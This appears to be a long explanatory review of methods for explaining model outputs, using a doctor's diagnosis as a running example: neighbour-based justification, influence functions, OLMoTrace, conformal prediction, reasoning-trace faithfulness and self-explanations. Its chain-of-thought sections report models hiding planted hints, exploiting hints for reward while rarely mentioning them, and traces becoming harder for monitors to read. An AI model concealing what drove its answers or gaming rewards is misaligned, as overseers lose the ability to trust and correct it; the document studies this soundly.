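Doctors often argue from precedent. The hospital's program could show the doctor ten earlier patients whose recordings resemble the current patient's, along with their final diagnoses, instead of highlighting parts of the current patient's record. The doctor can read those earlier records without knowing anything about the network and decide for herself whether the patients are alike in ways that matter for the diagnosis.

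### Neighbours inside the network

A program that looks for similar patients needs a measure of similarity. Comparing electrocardiograms point by point works badly, because two recordings of the same heart differ at almost every point if one starts half a beat later. Many methods therefore compare the network's activations and count two patients as neighbours in a layer if their activations there are close together.

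In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) use neighbouring training examples to decide when a classifier's output counts as knowledge. On the classical account, knowledge is justified true belief. Virani and colleagues treat the classifier's output as the belief. Nobody can check whether it is true at the time of prediction, so they drop that condition and ask only whether the training data justify the belief.

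Their method uses one to three layers, preferably including one near the input and one near the output. In each layer $i$ it finds the training examples near the new input $x$ and collects their labels into a set $S_i(x)$, the support. The justification $J(x)$ is the union of these sets, so it contains every label found among the neighbours in any chosen layer. If even one layer has no neighbours, $J(x)$ is empty. The method then compares $J(x)$ with the prediction:

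| Labels in the justification | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the predicted label | "I know" |
| The predicted label and at least one other | "I may know" |
| No labels, or only other labels | "I don't know" |

"I may know" is a signal to get more information, and a hospital could withhold the answer altogether on "I don't know".

Suppose the model predicts heart disease, and the program looks up the ten nearest patients in one layer. Nine had heart disease and one was healthy. The support is {heart disease, healthy}, so the verdict is "I may know". If all ten had had heart disease, it would have been "I know". The support lists which diagnoses appear but not how often, so a split of nine to one gives the same verdict as a split of one to nine, and the doctor would learn more from the ten cases than from the verdict. A single wrong label can be enough to turn "I know" into "I may know", and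 if 2% of the hospital's past diagnoses are wrong, about 18% of all groups of ten patients contain at least one wrong label ($1-0.98^{10}$).

A search for the ten nearest patients always returns ten, even if none of them resembles the patient in question. Virani and colleagues therefore also tried searching within a fixed radius, which can return no neighbours. A tiny radius makes every verdict "I don't know" and a huge one makes every verdict "I may know", so they chose the radius that produced the most "I know" verdicts on separate validation data. One radius may still be too strict for some kinds of input and too loose for others. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) sets a separate distance limit for each class. It also requires the neighbours to agree with the prediction, and a good score on one test can't make up for failing the other.

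On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the fixed-radius version gave "I know" for 59% of test images. The network was right on 99.7% of those and 90.7% of the rest. Accepting answers whenever the network's confidence score was high enough worked just as well on these images. But when Virani and colleagues altered the images to fool the network, the confidence threshold accepted 85% of them, and the network was right on fewer than 3% of those. The nearest-neighbour version accepted 22%, and the fixed radius accepted none. On altered traffic signs, though, the fixed radius still accepted 14%, and the network was wrong on nearly all of them.

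The network's own training determines which patients end up close together in a late layer, so the neighbours found there are not an independent check on its output. If the heart model relies on the signature of the cardiac ward's recording machine, it will place patients recorded on that brand near one another. Most patients recorded on that brand in the training data had heart disease, so a healthy patient recorded on it may get ten sick neighbours and the verdict "I know". A doctor who opens the ten records might notice that those patients have little in common with her own.

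### How much one training example mattered

The ten earlier patients can be close to the new patient without having affected the diagnosis. A patient's effect is how much the output would have changed if that patient had counted for less in training. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without that patient and compare the outputs, but this takes one retraining for every patient. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

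Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, write the influence of training example $i$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(i)=\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$, and its gradient at the trained parameters $\theta^*$ measures how that error changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average error over all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ converts it into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where such a change affects the error on the other examples less. The gradient of $f$, the output in question, converts that parameter change into a change in the output. Dividing the score by the number of training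 examples gives the estimated effect of removing example $i$.

A model that predicts the same number of days in hospital for everyone illustrates the steps. It learned that number from four patients who stayed 1, 2, 3 and 6 days. With half the squared error as its loss, the best prediction is the average, 3. The gradient of the loss for the last patient is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. The output is the parameter itself, so the output's gradient is 1. The influence is therefore −3, and dividing by four patients gives an estimated change of −0.75 if the last patient is removed, which lowers the prediction to 2.25 days. Retraining on the other three patients gives 2, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. It would get closer with more patients.

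The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction. Neural network training usually stops earlier, and the error surface has flat directions, so $H$ has no inverse. Researchers replace $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant in every direction, called damping. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the scores as measures of how strongly the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, not as direct predictions of what retraining would do.

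The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian and the gradients. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones, which summarise the signals entering the layer and the gradients at its output. For a model of that size, the gradient for each training example also takes up 16 GB. Heo and colleagues project each gradient onto a limited number of directions and use one bit per direction to store whether the value is positive or negative. Their estimates used less than 16 KB per example and matched uncompressed influence scores about as well as those of rival methods that used over 100 times the space.

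### Checking the estimates by retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods of predicting how changes to training data affect a model. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 400 times on altered versions of the training data. They compared each method's predictions with the actual changes on 50 test passages using rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

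| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update in the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods practical for large models are therefore the least accurate. MAGIC avoids the Hessian by tracing the effect of each example back through the whole training run, and *MAGIC* (2025) reported near-perfect predictions when random training data were dropped. But fine-tuning runs are short, and the method was less accurate over a longer one. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the calculation overflowed for 45% of the training blocks. When they limited the size of the numbers to prevent this, the correlation between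 its predictions and the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual training blocks hardly carried over to another run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, with correlations below 0.1. A claim that a particular example caused an answer may therefore hold for one trained model but not for another trained on the same data. The influence of whole kinds of example was more stable. With all the worked arithmetic examples removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. A study of the open language model Olmo 3, described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), also looked at categories. It estimated the influence of 5.68 million documents and found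 that answers about social situations relied unusually heavily on literature and other writing about people. Making the model unlearn the most influential literary documents hurt those answers more than making it unlearn random literary documents.

Even an accurate influence score may point to a passage that gives no reason to believe the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the sentences that express a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept the test questions that only the full model got right and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind, compared with at most 35% for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names,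 and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris alone can make "Paris" a more likely answer without mentioning France.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found the same mismatch in a model with 8 billion parameters. A conventional search for shared words was better at finding passages that state a fact than TrackStar, the paper's method for tracing influence. But training the model for one more step on the passages TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer more. The mismatch shrank as models and training sets grew. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support an output corroborative, and training sources that influenced it contributive.

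### Finding the output's words in the training text

Searching the training text for the model's own words takes far less computation than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose training data are public. The tool finds the longest stretches of a finished answer that occur word for word somewhere in 3.2 billion documents. It keeps the stretches that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer. The developers sorted the entire text in advance, alphabetically from every starting point, so a search through 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.5 seconds.

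A match can help a reader check an output. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words, and a reader could open one and judge how trustworthy it was. But the tool's developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Simon Willison, a software developer, reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025) that when he asked Olmo 3 for his biography, it wrongly said he worked at Anthropic. One of the matches for the biography was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about a different man.

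That phrase probably occurs in thousands of biographies, so deleting the displayed example would have changed nothing. A model can also reproduce rarer text after its apparent source is removed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some could be pieced together from shorter fragments, and some were predictable patterns such as counting. When stricter filters also removed partial copies, the figure fell to about 1%.

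The lack of a match proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks it into short fragments that many files share, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. Matches may also fall outside the part of the output that needs justifying. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which traced a model's moral judgements, 86% of the copied text was in the reasoning before the answer and about 1% was in the decision. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire that it makes intuitive sense to connect an output with matching training text, but that scientifically her team would not call the text the cause.

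### A guarantee from past errors

Conformal prediction uses the size of the model's errors on earlier cases, regardless of how closely those cases resemble the new patient, to attach a range or a list of possible labels to the prediction. Reliabilists accept this kind of track record as a justification.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose the hospital has 99 past patients whose data were not used to train the model. It runs the model on each and sorts the errors by size, smallest first. For a 90% guarantee, it uses the 90th error, say 4 mmHg, as the margin. If the model predicts a fall of 13 for a new patient, the doctor tells her to expect a fall of between 9 and 17 mmHg.

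In general, with $m$ past patients and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the method takes the error in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$. If $X$ is the new patient's data, $Y$ her true outcome and $C(X)$ the range, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ \geq\ 1-\alpha.$$

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This proof does not depend on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is extremely poor, though the range will then be wide (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The method requires only that the patients be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

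For a diagnosis, the error can be one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. The method then lists every label whose error would be within the limit. A doctor who gets the list {heart disease, healthy} learns that the model can't rule out either one for this patient at the chosen level.

The 90% is an average over all possible patients. Barber and colleagues point out that a 95% guarantee could hold overall even if every range for patients under 25 was wrong. If those patients make up 4% of the total, being right for 99% of everyone else still gives about 95% overall. Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like themselves, but without further assumptions such a guarantee requires ranges of infinite average length. With measurements like weight or blood pressure, no past patient has exactly the same values as the new one, so the data can't rule out that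 outcomes are different at precisely those values. Even a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires ranges about as wide as those for a 99.5% guarantee overall.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease. Overall coverage met its target, but standard methods fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and target examined. In one set of patients, ranges meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time did so for only about 83% of visits by people with more severe dementia, whose outcomes are harder to predict.

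Calibrating on each group separately is difficult when groups are small. With nine past patients and a 95% target, the formula requires the tenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the textbook solution is an infinite range. Using the largest of the nine errors instead gives only 90% coverage. Zhong and colleagues reused data across several splits and set a minimum width, which raised coverage for the group with severe dementia to 90%, with ranges about twice as wide.

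Even the average guarantee does not cover some patients. The 34-year-old athlete is the first person the hospital has recorded on its new machine. If the machine changes the recordings enough to affect the model's errors, she is not exchangeable with earlier patients, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

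## Reasoning written before the answer

A language model can write the doctor an argument about her own patient, which a track record can't provide. Before answering, many recent models write a reasoning trace that works through the question step by step (researchers often call it a chain of thought). The trace might include a description of an odd stretch of the electrocardiogram, a discussion of it in light of the patient's age and training, and the conclusion "heart disease". The doctor can read all of this without special tools, but the answer may have depended on very little of it.

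### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. For a question $x$, a trace $c$ of $n$ tokens and an answer $y$, the procedure is

$$c_t\sim M(\,\cdot\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}),\qquad y\sim M(\,\cdot\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_n),$$

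where $M$ is the model and $\sim$ means that the program draws the item on the left using the probabilities on the right.

Writing out reasoning can help because the whole trace is part of the input when the model produces its answer. A network has a fixed number of layers (42 in Google's small Gemma 2 9B), which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it has to output a token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), current reasoning models use traces extensively for this kind of serial computation.

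But the question is still in the input. If the model can work out the answer from $x$ alone, the probabilities for $y$ may be the same whatever the trace contains. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

A reasoning trace is causally faithful to the extent that the answer depends on it. Researchers can test this by keeping the question fixed, changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Explanatory faithfulness instead requires the trace to include the factors that influenced the answer. A model might follow its written reasoning exactly and still leave out why it started from those premises.

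### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut a trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to add a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

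One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the trace.

Each score below is roughly the chance that the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

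| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On school science questions, the model's answers hardly depended on its reasoning traces, probably because it could already answer correctly without them. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on a trace without being more likely to be right.

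A trace might also affect the answer through something other than its meaning. Its wording could hold a code, much as a selector network can signal a label with commas and full stops, or the extra tokens could simply give the network more room to compute. To test for a code, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the traces without seeing the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. To test for extra computation, they replaced the traces with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no trace. Both results suggest that the traces affected the answers through their meaning, although only for a 2023 model that wrote a few sentences at a time.

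Larger models depended on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after writing a trace than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues then used addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models again depended on the trace less, and harder sums increased the dependence.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 4% of the time on school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on harder reasoning puzzles. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 87%, 75% and 58%.

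Jia and Mu had used numerical mistakes only on the school mathematics questions, so they also tried them on a harder arithmetic task, where 64.5% of the mistakes led to wrong answers. They attribute nearly all the variation they could explain to difficulty. But the kind of mistake also seems to matter, since false statements in words changed at most about 24% of answers on the same arithmetic task.

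Tests like this can underestimate how much a model uses its trace. If the model corrects an inserted mistake using the number in the problem, its final answer doesn't change, even though it has used the trace. Jia and Mu had another language model separate these corrections from cases where Gemma silently ignored the mistake. The judge's estimate of the share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed inserted mistakes less often than Gemma, but that alone can't show whether it was ignoring its trace or correcting it.

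Developers can instead build a system in which the answer must depend on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues describe a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model writes a short program and an ordinary interpreter runs it to get the answer. The method works for problems that a program can express, but it doesn't explain how the model chose the program.

### Planting a hint

None of these tests can detect influences that the trace leaves out. Researchers look for those by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and answers "healthy". A researcher adds the line "A senior cardiologist believes this is heart disease" and runs the model again. If the answer changes to "heart disease", the researcher infers that the hint influenced it and checks whether the trace mentions the cardiologist. Across many questions, the result is the share of influenced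 answers whose traces mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the labels followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their traces gave other reasons.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to write long traces. According to Young, the researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six kinds of hint. Some hints cited an expert or the model's own earlier answer. Others put the supposed answer in a visual pattern, in the question's metadata, in the grading code or in information from unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude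 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, modestly raised the rates at which traces mentioned hints before the gains levelled off. In settings where that training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

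Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models switched to the wrong option the hint suggested in 10,276 runs, and 70% of the traces from those runs mentioned the hint. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of mentioning a hint, and that the model may have been updated between the two experiments. A second way of scoring the same traces raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%, and the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68% to 99%. A rate from a single study is therefore a poor guide to how often a model leaves things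 out.

Comparing the kinds of hint is more informative because the models and the judge were the same for each. Models mentioned a hint 79% of the time when it came from unauthorised access to an answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. Of these, the professor's opinion is most like a colleague's opinion in a patient's notes.

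Which text the doctor sees also matters. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 29% of final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers. A doctor who saw only that model's final answer would almost never learn that a colleague's note had changed it.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar failures occur without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". These answers cannot both be true, so the comparison in the trace probably did not decide both.

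### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network's computation involves many factors at once, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. On three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so many of the supposedly unfaithful traces had affected the answer.

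A hint can also influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. After reading the cardiologist's opinion, a model might list only the findings that point to heart disease, then conclude from that list that the patient has heart disease. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the rest. They found that traces carried part of the influence of unmentioned hints.

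They also measured how often a model mentions a hint if it gets several attempts. If $n$ traces led to the hinted answer and $m$ of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions it is

$$1-\binom{n-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which they average over the questions. For the small model Gemma 3 4B and a professor's hint, this reached about 0.9 with 16 attempts. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models, and it hardly rose at all for hints in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the missing mentions reflect incompleteness.

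The high figure offers limited reassurance to someone who reads only one trace. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. But a doctor normally reads one trace, so she would still have an 87% chance of missing the hint.

An incomplete trace is good enough for some purposes. Developers often monitor traces, with a person or another model looking for signs that a system is about to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring traces can be far more effective than watching only what the system does. A monitor can stop a harmful plan if the trace mentions it, even if the trace omits everything else that influenced the model.

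Traces seem to be most informative when the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 which found that traces tend to be faithful if the model needs them to perform well, and this fits the effect of difficulty in the mistake-insertion tests. A model that can't do a long calculation in its layers has to write out the intermediate results. But a trace the model needs may still leave out what the reader is looking for. For example, a model might have to write out its arithmetic but not its reasons for choosing the starting figures. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures at three levels of necessity in four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families.

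### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Models can do more and more tasks without a trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Models that predicted text better after this stage were also better at reasoning without a trace, and some changes in architecture helped too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

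This is awkward for developers because better prediction is the aim of pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. The post also discusses reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times. Looping gives a model more sequential steps per token, so it relies less on writing down intermediate results. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier OpenAI models.

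Tests outside the companies have had similar results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Developers also train models to shorten their traces, because long ones are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that after such training, traces were mostly less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions, but still mentioned biasing factors about as often as before. Where monitoring got worse, the loss depended on how short the traces were relative to the original model's, not on their absolute length.

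Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewarded traces for retaining as much information as possible about the model's output. This largely repaired models that had been deliberately trained to produce degraded traces, and it helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three safety benchmarks. With such a trace, the doctor would have a better idea of what the model will answer, and perhaps why, but not necessarily of whether the diagnosis is right.

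### Valid derivations and faithful ones

A trace can justify an answer even if it had no influence on it. A derivation is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, regardless of how the model reached the answer. In another example from Lanham and colleagues, the model added eight numbers in pairs. It wrote that 95 + 86, 98 + 42, 16 + 63 and 58 + 34 come to 181, 140, 79 and 92, and that these add up to 492. If the model would have answered 492 without writing anything, the trace is not causally faithful, but anyone can still check the sums and accept the answer.

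The altered television trace is the reverse case. The model followed it to a wrong answer, so it was causally faithful, but it did not support that answer. It was still useful, because a reader who noticed 20% in place of the question's 24% would know why to reject the answer.

A medical diagnosis rarely follows from its premises in this way. New information can undo most medical arguments, unlike a valid derivation from true premises. The athlete's hard training, for example, weakens the case for heart disease. If a colleague's note leads the model to list only the findings that point to heart disease, the doctor may confirm that every sentence in the trace is true and still reach the wrong diagnosis. She can protect herself by searching the record for findings the model left out, but then she is doing much of the diagnosis herself.

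## Explanations a model gives of its own answer

A self-explanation is a model's own account, addressed to a reader, of why it gave an answer. For example, a doctor who has no time to search a long reasoning trace can ask the model why it diagnosed heart disease. It might reply that the electrocardiogram suggests poor blood supply to the heart and that the patient gets chest pain when climbing stairs. This explanation is short and in plain language, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions. But the model writes it like any other text, with no step that compares it with the computation that produced the diagnosis.

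### How researchers get a model to explain itself

Early systems learned to explain their answers from explanations written by people. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with such explanations. Each pair also has a label for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence describes a man sweeping the ground and the second says he is asleep, a person might write that nobody sweeps while asleep.

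A model trained on explanations written by people learns to give reasons that sound human, but these may not be the actual reasons for its answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, note that one label can have several good justifications, and that a model may instead rely on an accidental pattern in its training data. Imitating human reasons would then hide that pattern.

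Modern chat models will explain themselves on request, without any examples. The request can come before or after the answer. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ the explanation, a model that answers first works as follows:

$$y\sim M(\,\cdot\mid x),\qquad z\sim M(\,\cdot\mid x,y).$$

An explanation written after the answer can't have causal faithfulness, because it can't have influenced the answer. It can still have explanatory faithfulness if it names the factors that did. Siegel and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024.

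A model will even explain answers it did not give. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) collected questions that models had got wrong, supplied the correct answers and had the same models explain those answers. These explanations can't have been accounts of how the models had answered, but as worked examples in later prompts they improved accuracy more, on average, than the models' explanations of their own wrong answers.

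*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt self-explanations. Language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made. Models also tend to give answers that users want to hear, or make things up, so a wrong answer can come with a coherent rationale. The lack of access may not be total, since the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation and could in principle carry some information from one to the other, though experiments are needed to test whether they do.

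### Changing one word

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues devised the counterfactual test in 2023, according to *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). A researcher inserts a word into a question and runs the model again in a fresh conversation. If the answer changes, the word influenced it, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the word. The test resembles the hint tests on reasoning traces, but the inserted word is an ordinary adjective or adverb chosen at random.

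In one case, researchers gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. The model gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text didn't settle the matter. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the text established that the man was outdoors. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention "greyish", the word that had changed its answer. The reason it gave is sensible, but it applied equally to the original text, where the man was also sweeping the ground.

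An explanation can also be faithful but illogical. A Llama 2 model read that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". Describing the horses as "joyous" in the text shifted about 70 percentage points of probability between the labels, and the model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". The explanation named the word that had influenced the model, but its reasoning was wrong because joyous horses can also be scrawny.

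### Comparing mentions with influence

The original test covers only cases where the answer changed, so a model can easily cheat by repeating the whole question as its explanation. It will mention every influential word and get a perfect score, but the reader won't learn which words mattered. An informative explanation has to leave out the words that made no difference.

Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose researchers make 100 small changes to patients' records, one at a time, and get these (invented) results:

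| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | $a=12$ | $b=8$ |
| Answer stayed the same | $c=8$ | $d=72$ |

The original test gives 12 out of 20, or 60%. The correlational version, Phi-CCT, uses all four numbers:

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{12\times72-8\times8}{\sqrt{20\times80\times20\times80}}=\frac{800}{1600}=0.5.$$

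A score of 1 means that the model mentioned a change exactly when the change affected its answer, and 0 means that whether it mentioned a change was unrelated to whether the change had an effect.

If the model always mentions the change, the table becomes $a=20$, $b=0$, $c=80$, $d=0$. The original test now gives 100%, but $ad-bc$ is zero. If the model never mentions it, the table is $a=0$, $b=20$, $c=0$, $d=80$, and $ad-bc$ is also zero. In both cases the full formula gives zero divided by zero, because a correlation is defined only when both quantities vary, and researchers count the result as zero. For a model that mentions half the changes regardless of their effect, the score is defined and equals zero, since $10\times40-10\times40=0$. Siegel and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough data, a model whose mentions are statistically independent of influence has an expected score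 of zero.

The difference matters in practice. Llama 2 70B omitted influential words from 24% of its explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and from 29% on e-SNLI. The original test therefore rates the ECQA explanations as slightly more faithful. Their correlation with influence was only 0.08, though, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI, because the ECQA explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question. (These two figures come from an earlier form of the test, which uses the size of the shift in the model's probabilities instead of a yes or no. Phi-CCT needs only the answers, so it also works on commercial models that don't reveal probabilities, and the two scores agree closely.)

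A model's phi-CCT score can fall simply because fewer changes affect its answer. In the invented table, the model mentions 60% of influential changes and 10% of the others. If it kept those rates but only 1.4% of the changes affected its answer, its score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.19, because most of its mentions would be false alarms. The 1.4% figure is realistic, since random insertions changed that share of Qwen2.5-72B's answers on one dataset. Siegel and colleagues therefore also ask each model for explanations of five different lengths and plot the rate of correct mentions against the rate of false alarms. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones, and it doesn't depend on how rare influential changes are.

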